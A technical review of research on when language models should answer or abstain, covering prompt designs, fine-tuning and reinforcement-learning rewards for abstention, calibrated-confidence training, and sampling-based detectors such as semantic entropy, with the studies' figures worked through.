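Every part of the prompt improves J. Without the request for confidence, the model abstained on three quarters of the questions, including many it would have got right. Zong and colleagues conclude that stating a number helps the model assess itself. Another possible reason is that a model that can attach a confidence of 0.4 to its answer can express doubt without abstaining. Llama's behaviour would fit either explanation. It answered almost nothing when the prompt only permitted it to abstain, but answered 93% of the questions when the prompt also asked for confidence and stated payoffs of +1 and −1.

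Measured by points, however, the full prompt did worse than a model that always abstains, while the version without verbal confidence did slightly better. Answering earns more than abstaining, on average, only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be correct, and 64% of the full prompt's answers were correct, against 74% without verbal confidence. Whatever the payoffs are, losing 10% of the correct answers lowers J as much as letting through another 10% of the errors. J measures how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, but an operator with a particular penalty in mind should look at utility as well.

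The effect of each part also depends on the model. Adding the +0.4 reward for abstaining raised GPT-5 mini's J from 0.21 to 0.38, and the norms then raised it to 0.44. The reward left Gemini's J at about 0.22, but the norms raised it to 0.38. Both parts raised Llama's J, but the norms raised it more, from 0.24 to 0.49.

Surprisingly, these general norms work even though none of them mentions abstaining. On GPT-5 mini, each norm on its own reduced selective risk from 41.8% to between 36.5% and 39.5%. "Do not make assumptions without evidence" had the largest individual effect, and all five norms together reduced it to 35.5%. Zong and colleagues argue that the content of the norms matters, because different norms affected different measures. But they didn't test a neutral system prompt of similar length, so some of the effect could come from having any serious instructions in the prompt.

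Across five models and three sets of questions, the full prompt had a higher J than the versions without norms in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified, where the norms raised the share of errors withheld from 35% to 45% but reduced the share of correct answers kept from 83% to 67%.

The gains were often small outside PopQA. J ranged from 0.29 to 0.49 on PopQA, from 0.07 to 0.18 on TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), and from 0.06 to 0.27 on SimpleQA Verified. Gemini got only 8% of its TriviaQA answers wrong to begin with, which left little to improve. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 mini could answer so few questions correctly that its selective risk was 87% with or without I-CALM.

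### What the payoffs control

If a model's chance of being correct is p, answering scores p − (1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining when p is above 0.70. If a wrong answer loses 100 points instead of 1, answering scores higher on average only when p − 100(1 − p) > 0.4, which requires p above about 0.994.

Zong and colleagues tested such extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, using a prompt that included the confidence request but not the norms. The coverage figures in the last two rows follow from their error and retention rates.

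| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if p exceeds | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 41.8% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.994 | 69% | 42.5% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.014 | about 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | about 43% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had no visible effect on the model's behaviour, which matches the flat response to stated penalties in the previous section's experiments. At that penalty the model lost about 29 points per question, while always abstaining would have earned it 0.4. The large reward for abstaining did change the model's behaviour. Abstaining earned 40 times as much as a correct answer, so the model should never have answered, but it still answered more than 40% of the questions.

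When Zong and colleagues multiplied all three payoffs by 100, to +100, −100 and +40, the threshold stayed at 0.70 and coverage at 68%. So the drop in coverage depended at least partly on how the reward for abstaining compared with the other payoffs, not just on the figure 40.

Within the more ordinary range of 0.2 to 0.8, however, the size of that reward hardly mattered. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Without norms, coverage was 69%, 69%, 68% and 65%. With norms, it was 59%, 56%, 59% and 61%, so the model answered slightly more at the strictest threshold than at the loosest. Introducing a reward had a much larger effect than increasing it, lowering coverage from 85% with no stated reward to 69% with a reward of 0.2.

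Mentioning a reward for abstaining in the prompt changes the balance between coverage and risk, and mentioning a penalty changes it less. The specific numbers don't change it unless they are extremely lopsided, so Zong and colleagues are only partly right to describe the payoffs as setting that balance. An operator can use payoffs to make GPT-5 mini more cautious, but can't obtain a 90% threshold by writing payoffs that imply one.

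### Splitting the decision into steps

In I-CALM, the model must answer, judge its confidence and apply the payoffs in a single reply. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu and colleagues test splitting these tasks across three consecutive prompts. The model first answers the question without being told about any scoring. In the second prompt, it sees its answer and gives a confidence score. In the third, it sees the answer, the confidence score and the scoring rule, and decides whether to submit the answer or abstain.

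Wu and colleagues compared this chain with three alternatives: a single prompt that listed the same three steps, a plain statement of the rule, and no rule. The table gives the average utility of six models at L = 8, where t is 0.89. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Prompt | MMLU | MedQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 |
| Rule stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 |
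| Three steps in one prompt | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 |

Putting the steps in separate prompts helped a great deal, while listing them in one prompt barely helped. Even so, the chain of separate prompts beat always abstaining only on MMLU, and only slightly.

On GPQA, where the models got about half the questions wrong, even abstaining at random would have raised utility, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that abstention became selective. GPT-4o's results on MedQA are better evidence. It scored 0.15 without a rule, and always abstaining scores 0, so abstaining at random would have scored between the two. With the chain it scored 0.48, which is possible only if it abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. The same reasoning applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rose from 0.05 to 0.32.

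The chain also made some models respond to the size of the penalty. GPT-4o scored −1.12 on GPQA at L = 4 but −0.05 at L = 8. Answering the same questions would have given a worse score under the larger penalty, so it must have answered far fewer at L = 8, possibly because many of its stated confidences lay between the two thresholds of 80% and 89%.

### Why separate prompts help

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to expected-value calculations, which models had skipped when they also had to solve a question. The measurements in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* partly support this. On GPQA, the models calculated an expected value in 9% of replies to the single three-step prompt and in 50% of replies to the chain. Accuracy barely changed, from 46% to 48%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed only from 34 to 31 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the share of replies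 with a calculation rose from 2% to 98%, and utility rose from −3.29 to −0.05.

But calculation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o mini made calculations in only 10% of its replies to the chain, yet its utility rose from −4.33 to −0.97. Gemini 1.5 Pro made them in 59% and improved only from −2.90 to −2.13. GPT-4o mini may have just abstained more on everything. When a correct answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, so that even a blind guess gained points on average, the chain lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.32 to 0.14 of the maximum.

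The information in the prompt when a model judges its answer also seems to matter. The second prompt included only the letter of the chosen option. When Wu and colleagues added the reasoning that had led to it, the models' confidence on MMLU became less accurate, and final scores fell in 10 of 12 comparisons. Models may be too likely to accept their own reasoning when it is in context, as it always is when a single prompt covers both answering and judging.

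Models trained to reason at length before answering still benefited from the chain. Compared with stating the rule alone, the chain raised o3-mini's score on GPQA at L = 8 from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23, though both stayed below zero.

The chain needs three calls to the model per question. Its last step is optional, because a line of code can compare the confidence score from the second prompt with t. Wu and colleagues suggest giving the model a calculator for that step, but they didn't compare the model's final decisions with those of an external threshold. When guessing scores better on average than abstaining, they recommend leaving out the option to abstain.

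### Paraphrases, tips and threats

A prompt that works may fail when reworded. Wu and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt. On GPQA at L = 8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility ranged from −2.79 to −2.17 when the prompt stated the rule, from −2.15 to −1.28 with the three steps in one prompt, and from −0.45 to −0.36 with the chain. Stating the rule had improved this model's average by 0.38, which is less than the spread between paraphrases, so a test with one wording could easily have missed or exaggerated the improvement. For GPT-4o mini on MedQA at L = 4, two versions of the three-step prompt scored about 0.03 and the third scored −0.57.

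There is less evidence on I-CALM. Zong and colleagues paraphrased the request for confidence four ways, using GPT-4o mini, and the quality of the stated confidence scores hardly changed. They didn't paraphrase the payoffs or test other wordings of each norm. Stable confidence scores don't guarantee a stable abstention rate, as Gemma's sensitivity to rewording showed.

Some users promise a model a tip for a correct answer or threaten it over a wrong one. These prompts don't specify the reward for abstaining, so they give the model no confidence threshold for deciding when to answer. Taken literally, neither makes abstention selective, because a tip alone favours answering every question and a threat alone favours answering none.

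The extreme payoffs in I-CALM are close to numerical versions of a tip and a threat. A reward of 100 for a correct answer lowered J from 0.38 to 0.34, and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one left it at 0.38. These were points in a scoring rule that also rewarded abstaining, so a tip or threat in words might work differently. The norm closest to a threat is "Be responsible for your words and their consequences". Used alone, it reduced selective risk by 2.3 percentage points, the smallest reduction among the five norms.

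## How is abstention trained into a model?

Prompts can make a model abstain more, but the size of the stated penalty has little effect. A developer with access to the weights can instead try to train the model to decide when to abstain. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the reply the model should give to each training question. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

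### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

Supervised fine-tuning for abstention starts by testing which training questions the model answers correctly. The standard early example is R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024). According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024), the trainer asks the model each training question once and checks the answer. The trainer keeps the correct answers in the training set, replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", and trains the model on both.

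R-Tuning tests the model only once on each question, so if the model gets a question right 60% of the time, there is a 40% chance that R-Tuning will label it "I don't know", whatever threshold t the developer has in mind. A variant called R-Tuning-U needs no answer key. It samples several answers to each question and teaches the model to abstain on the half of the questions where the answers vary most. But it compares only the wording, so two differently worded sentences that both name Paris as the capital of France count as disagreement.

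Tjandra and colleagues replaced that measure with semantic entropy, which tracks how much the sampled answers differ in meaning (the next section explains how). For each question, they took one standard answer from Llama 3 8B and ten more with more randomness. If the semantic entropy of the ten was above a cut-off, the training reply became "I don't know the answer." Otherwise it was the model's standard answer, right or wrong. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a mistake that the model makes consistently becomes the training reply.

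They trained on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, and on a mixture, and measured each model's distance from a perfect one. For a model that gets C of N questions right and I wrong,

distance = √[(I² + (N − C)²) / 2N²].

A perfect model scores 0, a model that gets everything wrong scores 1, and a model that always abstains scores about 0.71.

| Questions | Untrained | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy |
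|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence answers, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| Sentence answers, new dataset | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

Semantic entropy gave the best result in every row, but on sentence answers it improved on the untrained model by only about 4%. R-Tuning did worse than no training in three of the four rows. Tjandra and colleagues report a reduction in hallucination of up to 30.1%, but that figure is the reduction in this distance compared with R-Tuning-U, the weakest method on sentence answers, not a reduction in the number of wrong answers.

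The labels need no answer key, but Tjandra and colleagues used one to choose the entropy cut-off. They trained a separate model at each of nine cut-offs and kept the model that did best on 500 questions with known answers.

### Over-abstention and stale labels

A model that learns to say "I don't know" may say it too often. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version of R-Tuning as a baseline for their method. They sampled 256 answers to each question and labeled the question "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets.

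Without retrieved documents, the trained Qwen model got 11% of questions wrong on average, down from 61%. But it got 10% right, down from 23%, because it abstained on nearly 80%. Llama, trained the same way, abstained on about 47%. At L = 1, both models still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

After R-Tuning on factual questions, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, and the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems. The "I don't know" labels don't explain the whole drop, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, with no abstentions, cut GSM8K accuracy to 16.3%. Another method trained the model on its own reasoning, using a sample that ended in "I don't know" for unknown questions and one that reached the correct answer for the rest. This kept GSM8K accuracy at 79.5%, but the model abstained on only 0.9% of the problems.

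In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used R-Tuning's labels as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. After the warm-up, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B abstained about 60% of the time, and later training couldn't reverse this. The base model got about half of the questions wrong, so about half of its training examples had the same three-word abstention as the answer. A model can learn to repeat that reply without learning when to use it. Jha and colleagues suggest limiting abstentions to 20% or 30% of the examples.

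Labels also become outdated during training, because they record what the model knew beforehand. The model may learn some of the facts marked as unknown, or forget others it knew. Wei and colleagues tested labels of this kind in reinforcement learning by giving Llama a bonus for abstaining on questions it had failed before training. Average utility at L = 1 fell from 0.256 to 0.232, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. The drop is small, but the extra labelling brought no benefit.

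### How reinforcement learning rewards an abstention

Reinforcement learning needs an answer key, but it doesn't need labels for what the model knows, because it scores replies that the current model has just written. In the usual method, the model writes several replies to one question, perhaps eight, and training makes the replies whose reward is above the group's average more likely.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give a version in which the arithmetic is easy to follow. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. This is the penalty rule with every score divided by 1 + L. Each reply then gets an "advantage", which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

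advantage = its reward − mean reward of the other replies.

Suppose every reply in the group is an answer. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let a be the share of the other replies that are correct. The reply earns c − t and the others average a − t, so

advantage = (c − t) − (a − t) = c − a.

The threshold has cancelled out. However severe the penalty, this group teaches the model exactly what ordinary accuracy training would.

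Now suppose one reply abstains and the rest are answers. The abstention earns 0, so

advantage = 0 − (a − t) = t − a.

If three of the seven answers are correct and t = 0.75, the abstention's advantage is 0.75 − 3/7, or about +0.32, so training makes abstaining on this question more likely. If six were correct, the advantage would be 0.75 − 6/7, or about −0.11, and training would make abstaining less likely. The signal therefore applies the decision rule from the first section, using the model's success rate on its own samples in place of p.

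Training also keeps improving the answers. In the first example, each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.61 and each wrong one −0.54, so training reinforces the correct answers more than the abstention. Ordinary accuracy scoring instead gives an abstention the same reward as a wrong answer. The abstention's advantage is then −a, which is never positive, so training with this scoring tends to eliminate abstention.

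The formula also implies that training can get stuck in two ways. A model that never abstains never produces the mixed groups in which the threshold matters, and even a model that abstains in 1% of replies produces an abstention in only about 8% of groups of eight. Once a model always abstains, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so it gets no training signal to start answering again. Both problems occurred in the experiments below.

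### Reinforced Hesitation

After finding that stated penalties barely changed existing models' behavior, Mohamadi and colleagues made the same scoring rule the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each value of L and stated in the prompt that the model may abstain.

Mohamadi and colleagues ran their most controlled test on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model must work out which of five to seven people are knights and which are knaves. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, at penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. They report that errors fell below 2% with a penalty of 1 or more, but their detailed figures for a penalty of 1 (77.5% correct, 19.5% abstentions) imply about 3%. The model trained with that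 penalty abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

The model trained with a penalty of L = 20 ended up abstaining on everything. This was a failure of training, because always abstaining earns 0 points, while the model trained at L = 10 would average 0.559 points at a penalty of 20. The L = 10 model also came close to always abstaining. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300.

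Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns of the table compare each model's utility, at the penalty used in its training, with that of the model trained without a penalty.

| Penalty L | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Utility | Utility of the L = 0 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
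| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.35 | −0.26 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed 2.5 points of wrong answers but also 19 points of correct ones. That still improves the score at a penalty of 10, since 2.5 × 10 is more than 19. All five models scored higher at their own penalty than they would have by always abstaining, which few prompts in the earlier sections achieved. The results may slightly overstate performance, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to keep.

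The models tended to abstain on problems that the L = 0 model was less likely to get right. That model was right 88.5% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time on the 154 problems where the L = 1 model mostly abstained, and 75% on the 878 where the L = 10 model mostly abstained. Many of those 878 problems were solvable, but 75% is still well below the 91% accuracy needed to justify answering under a penalty of 10.

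Maths and logic test reasoning, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions that depend more on recall. Before penalty training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 changed the model's abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%. Training with those same two penalties produced models that abstained on 46% and 93% of the questions, respectively. The model trained with a penalty of 5 got 87% of its answers right, compared with 50% for the model trained without a penalty. On MedQA, which has much longer questions and wasn't in its training data, it answered 6% of the questions and got 86% of those right.

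The medical model trained at L = 10 abstained on 99.6% of questions. This was close to reasonable, because none of the medical models reached 91% accuracy even on the questions they chose to answer.

### Cascades

An operator with several of these models can run them as a cascade, starting with the most cautious. The question goes to the L = 10 model first. If a model abstains, the question passes to the next, in the order L = 5, L = 2, L = 1 and L = 0, until one of them answers.

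On the logic puzzles, the full cascade answered 88.1% correctly, using 2.2 queries per puzzle on average. On MATH, it answered 90.0% correctly with 1.58 queries. Sampling 16 answers from the L = 0 model and taking the most common one did slightly better, at 91.1%, but used ten times as many queries.

The last model in the chain almost never abstains, so the full cascade loses nearly all the caution gained from training. It got 10.0% of the MATH problems wrong, not far below the 11.4% of the L = 0 model alone. Stopping after the L = 1 model gives 88.5% correct, 4.6% abstentions and 6.9% wrong. At a penalty of 1, this scores 0.82 points per problem, about the same as the L = 1 model alone. Cascades are therefore mainly a compute-efficient way to raise accuracy.

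A single model can also retry after abstaining, since its replies vary and the next attempt may produce an answer. With up to 64 attempts, the L = 1 puzzle model's correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its errors rose from about 3% to 7%. Retrying was worthwhile at L = 1 but would not be under a heavy enough penalty.

### Choosing the reward for abstaining

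TruthRL (Wei et al.) uses a single reward scheme, equivalent to L = 1. The table gives Llama's averages over the four factual question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The accuracy reward treats abstentions as errors.

| Method | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Utility, no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Utility, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
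| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | −0.209 | 37.7% | 54.1% | −0.164 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | −0.136 | 40.1% | 48.8% | −0.087 |
| Accuracy reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | −0.267 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.045 |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 0.105 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.256 |

Without documents, TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers and lost hardly any correct ones, while R-Tuning lost more than a third of the correct answers. With documents, TruthRL also raised accuracy. On CRAG, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and wrong ones fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. TruthRL's abstention behavior also transferred better than R-Tuning's. On GSM8K, the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. But on MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, utility stayed just below zero both with and without documents.

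Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that 0 strikes the best balance. That conclusion depends on their scoring all three models at L = 1. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a reward of 0.5 for abstaining sets t at 0.75, which is the threshold for L = 3. At L = 3, the model trained with the 0.5 reward would score 0.03 on CRAG, and the model trained with 0 would score −0.02. The best reward for abstaining therefore depends on how harmful errors are where the model is used.

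Using MedMCQA, Jha and colleagues varied the abstention reward more widely. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds t = (1 + r)/2.

| Reward r | Threshold t | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

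Both models correctly abstained more as the threshold rose. Never abstaining at t = 0.25 is also correct with four options, since a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. At r = 0.3, Qwen got 48% of the questions right and 10% wrong, compared with 65% and 27% before training. Granite stopped answering altogether at the same reward, so a reward that works for one model can fail for another. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

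On MATH, where the model writes its own answer instead of picking an option, reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain, for the reason derived above. Before training, Granite abstained in about 0.03% of its replies, so only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would have contained an abstention to reward.

Jha and colleagues overcame this with a supervised warm-up on examples with a random 30% of the answers changed to "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, Granite got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They point out that it made half as many errors as the base model. But the version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. At r = −0.5 an error loses only a third of a point on the penalty scale, so that version scores 0.55 and the version with the warm-up scores 0.26. The warm-up made abstention possible, but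 the harm to the model's maths outweighed the benefit.

The random labels still did better than R-Tuning's labels. With R-Tuning's labels and the same reward, Granite answered 21% of questions correctly and 34% incorrectly, and abstained on 44%. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger share of "I don't know" replies in the R-Tuning warm-up.

### One model for every threshold

Using a separate model for each penalty is awkward for an operator when the harm from a wrong answer varies from question to question. An alternative is to train one model on prompts that state different penalties and reward it accordingly. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

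They suggest that the model had mostly learned to behave as if the penalty were always the average, 3.6. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its expected reward is the same as it would be with a fixed penalty of 3.6, so training can easily teach it to ignore the number. A model trained with that fixed penalty did slightly better than the one that was given the penalty.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, ran into the same problem in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3 4B on maths problems, stating a random threshold t between 0 and 1 each time. The abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold, and the model abstained too much even at t = 0, where it should always answer. The averaging argument may explain this too. The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit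 as t approaches 1, so its average over all thresholds is infinite. Training would therefore push a model that ignores the threshold towards abstaining. The later comparison of approaches covers threshold training on Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another solution is to train the model to state its chance of being correct and have a program compare that number with t. This training doesn't depend on the penalty, so the operator can change t without retraining the model.

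Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns only −0.01.

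Damani and colleagues prove that a model earns the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model that gives an answer sure to be wrong and states zero confidence therefore gets a reward of 0, less than it would expect from any answer that might be correct, given with accurate confidence.

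The proof depends on the squared penalty being bounded. With a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would score 0, so the model would do better by giving useless answers.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. RLCR gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary accuracy training (62.1% compared with 63.0%), but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On maths, the gap was 0.26 after accuracy training and 0.10 after RLCR. On six other datasets not used in training, it was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after accuracy training and 0.21 after RLCR.

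Ranking improved less than calibration. On HotpotQA, a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold on that confidence would still let many errors through and withhold many correct answers.

Wu and colleagues derived the same formula from the abstention rule. They supposed that a program releases an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t, and averaged the resulting reward over every threshold from 0 to 1. The average is 2qc − q², which equals Damani and colleagues' reward. So training a model for accurate confidence is equivalent to training it for all thresholds at once, with equal weight on each.

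This worked where stating the threshold had failed. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, the trained 4B model got 39.5% right, slightly more than the 36.1% after accuracy training. Correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 90% of the time, compared with 79% after accuracy training and 71% for GPT-5, which solved far more of the problems (68%). Wu and colleagues also took confidence from the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward. On these problems, the critic had the lowest calibration error of all, 0.06 compared with 0.18 for stated confidence.

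Wu and colleagues also tested the maths-trained model on SimpleQA, and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers to new domains. The ranking improved from 56% to 70%, and the calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. But the model's answer was correct for only 6% of these questions. With a cut-off at 50% confidence, it made the right decision (answering when correct, abstaining when wrong) on 54% of them, whereas always abstaining would have been right on 94%. The model must have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly. The critic did worse, with a calibration error of 0.67. So part of the skill transfers, but not enough for the confidence scores to be usable on a new subject without adjusting the cut-off.

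### Trained abstention or trained confidence?

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. They trained an RLCR model on the same problems and released its answers only when its confidence reached L/(1 + L). The last column shows the advantage of Reinforced Hesitation in points per 100 problems.

| Penalty L | RLCR: correct / wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: correct / wrong | Difference |
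|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% / 11.3% | 88.5% / 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% | +18.6 |

In theory the two approaches should perform equally well, since a perfectly calibrated model with the right cut-off makes the best possible decisions. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a model of limited capacity does better when it learns only whether to answer or abstain, instead of an exact probability for every answer.

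The large gap at L = 10 is partly due to the cut-off of 0.91. RLCR's confidence was imperfect near that value, and many correct answers fell just below it. With the cut-off of 0.83 from the row above, RLCR would have scored 0.23 at L = 10 instead of 0.17, and the gap would have shrunk from 18.6 points to about 12. Tuning the cut-off on problems with known answers might narrow it further. RLCR also needed only one model, while Reinforced Hesitation needed five. The specialist looks better for a fixed, high penalty, but the confidence model is more practical when penalties change often.

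### What laboratories disclose

Little is public about how large commercial models learn to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues note that frontier reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, go through reinforcement learning but that their developers haven't documented the reward functions. The open model Tulu 3 has a published recipe, which rewards only correct answers. Meta researchers co-wrote *TruthRL*, and ByteDance researchers led the work on behaviorally calibrated training, but both teams trained small open models.

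OpenAI's guidelines rank abstaining above a wrong answer but don't give the reward used to train this behavior. The 2026 models described earlier, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, abstain much more than o4-mini did. The cause could be a penalty for errors, relabelled examples or some other change in training, and the models' scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

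## How can extra decoding passes detect an unreliable answer?

An operator who can't retrain a model can still use a program to score its answers and withhold the doubtful ones. Some scores compare answers from several passes (runs of the model) on the same question, because a model that lacks a fact often makes up a different one each time. Other scores rate a single finished answer, and some of these need no extra pass.

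### Semantic entropy

A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call wrong answers that depend on chance "confabulations". For example, when asked repeatedly with the same prompt which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

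Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, detects them by comparing the meanings of sampled answers, not their wording. The 2024 version has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times with plenty of randomness. Also take one answer with the randomness nearly off, which serves as the model's best answer.
2. Group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other, given the question. A language model judges this, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group.
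3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. A program would release the answer when all ten agree and withhold it when all ten differ. With groups of 6, 3 and 1, the decision would depend on the program's cut-off.

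If the program has access to the model's token probabilities, it can weight each group by the probability of its answers instead of by the number of answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well, so the method also works for models that return only text.

Requiring entailment in both directions can split answers that a person would count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave 1 October 1998 while others gave just 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program treated them as different answers and flagged a correct answer.

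The usual measure of such a score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores get 50% and perfect ranking gets 100%. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 79%, compared with 70% for P(True) and 69% for entropy computed from the wording alone. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old.

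### Checking one answer against the others

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also samples several answers, but it compares each one with the answer the user would see. It then averages the results into a score for how well the samples support that answer.

The difference matters when the main answer disagrees with most of the samples. Suppose nine of ten samples give 1912 and one gives 1915. The entropy is about 0.33 whichever date is the main answer. SelfCheckGPT would score 1912 high and 1915 low.

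*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on four newer models and three sets of questions, using five samples per question. SelfCheckGPT had an average AUROC of 78.3%, and semantic entropy had 76.1%. Another method, Deg, reached 78.2% by adding up how strongly every pair of samples agrees, without sorting the samples into groups.

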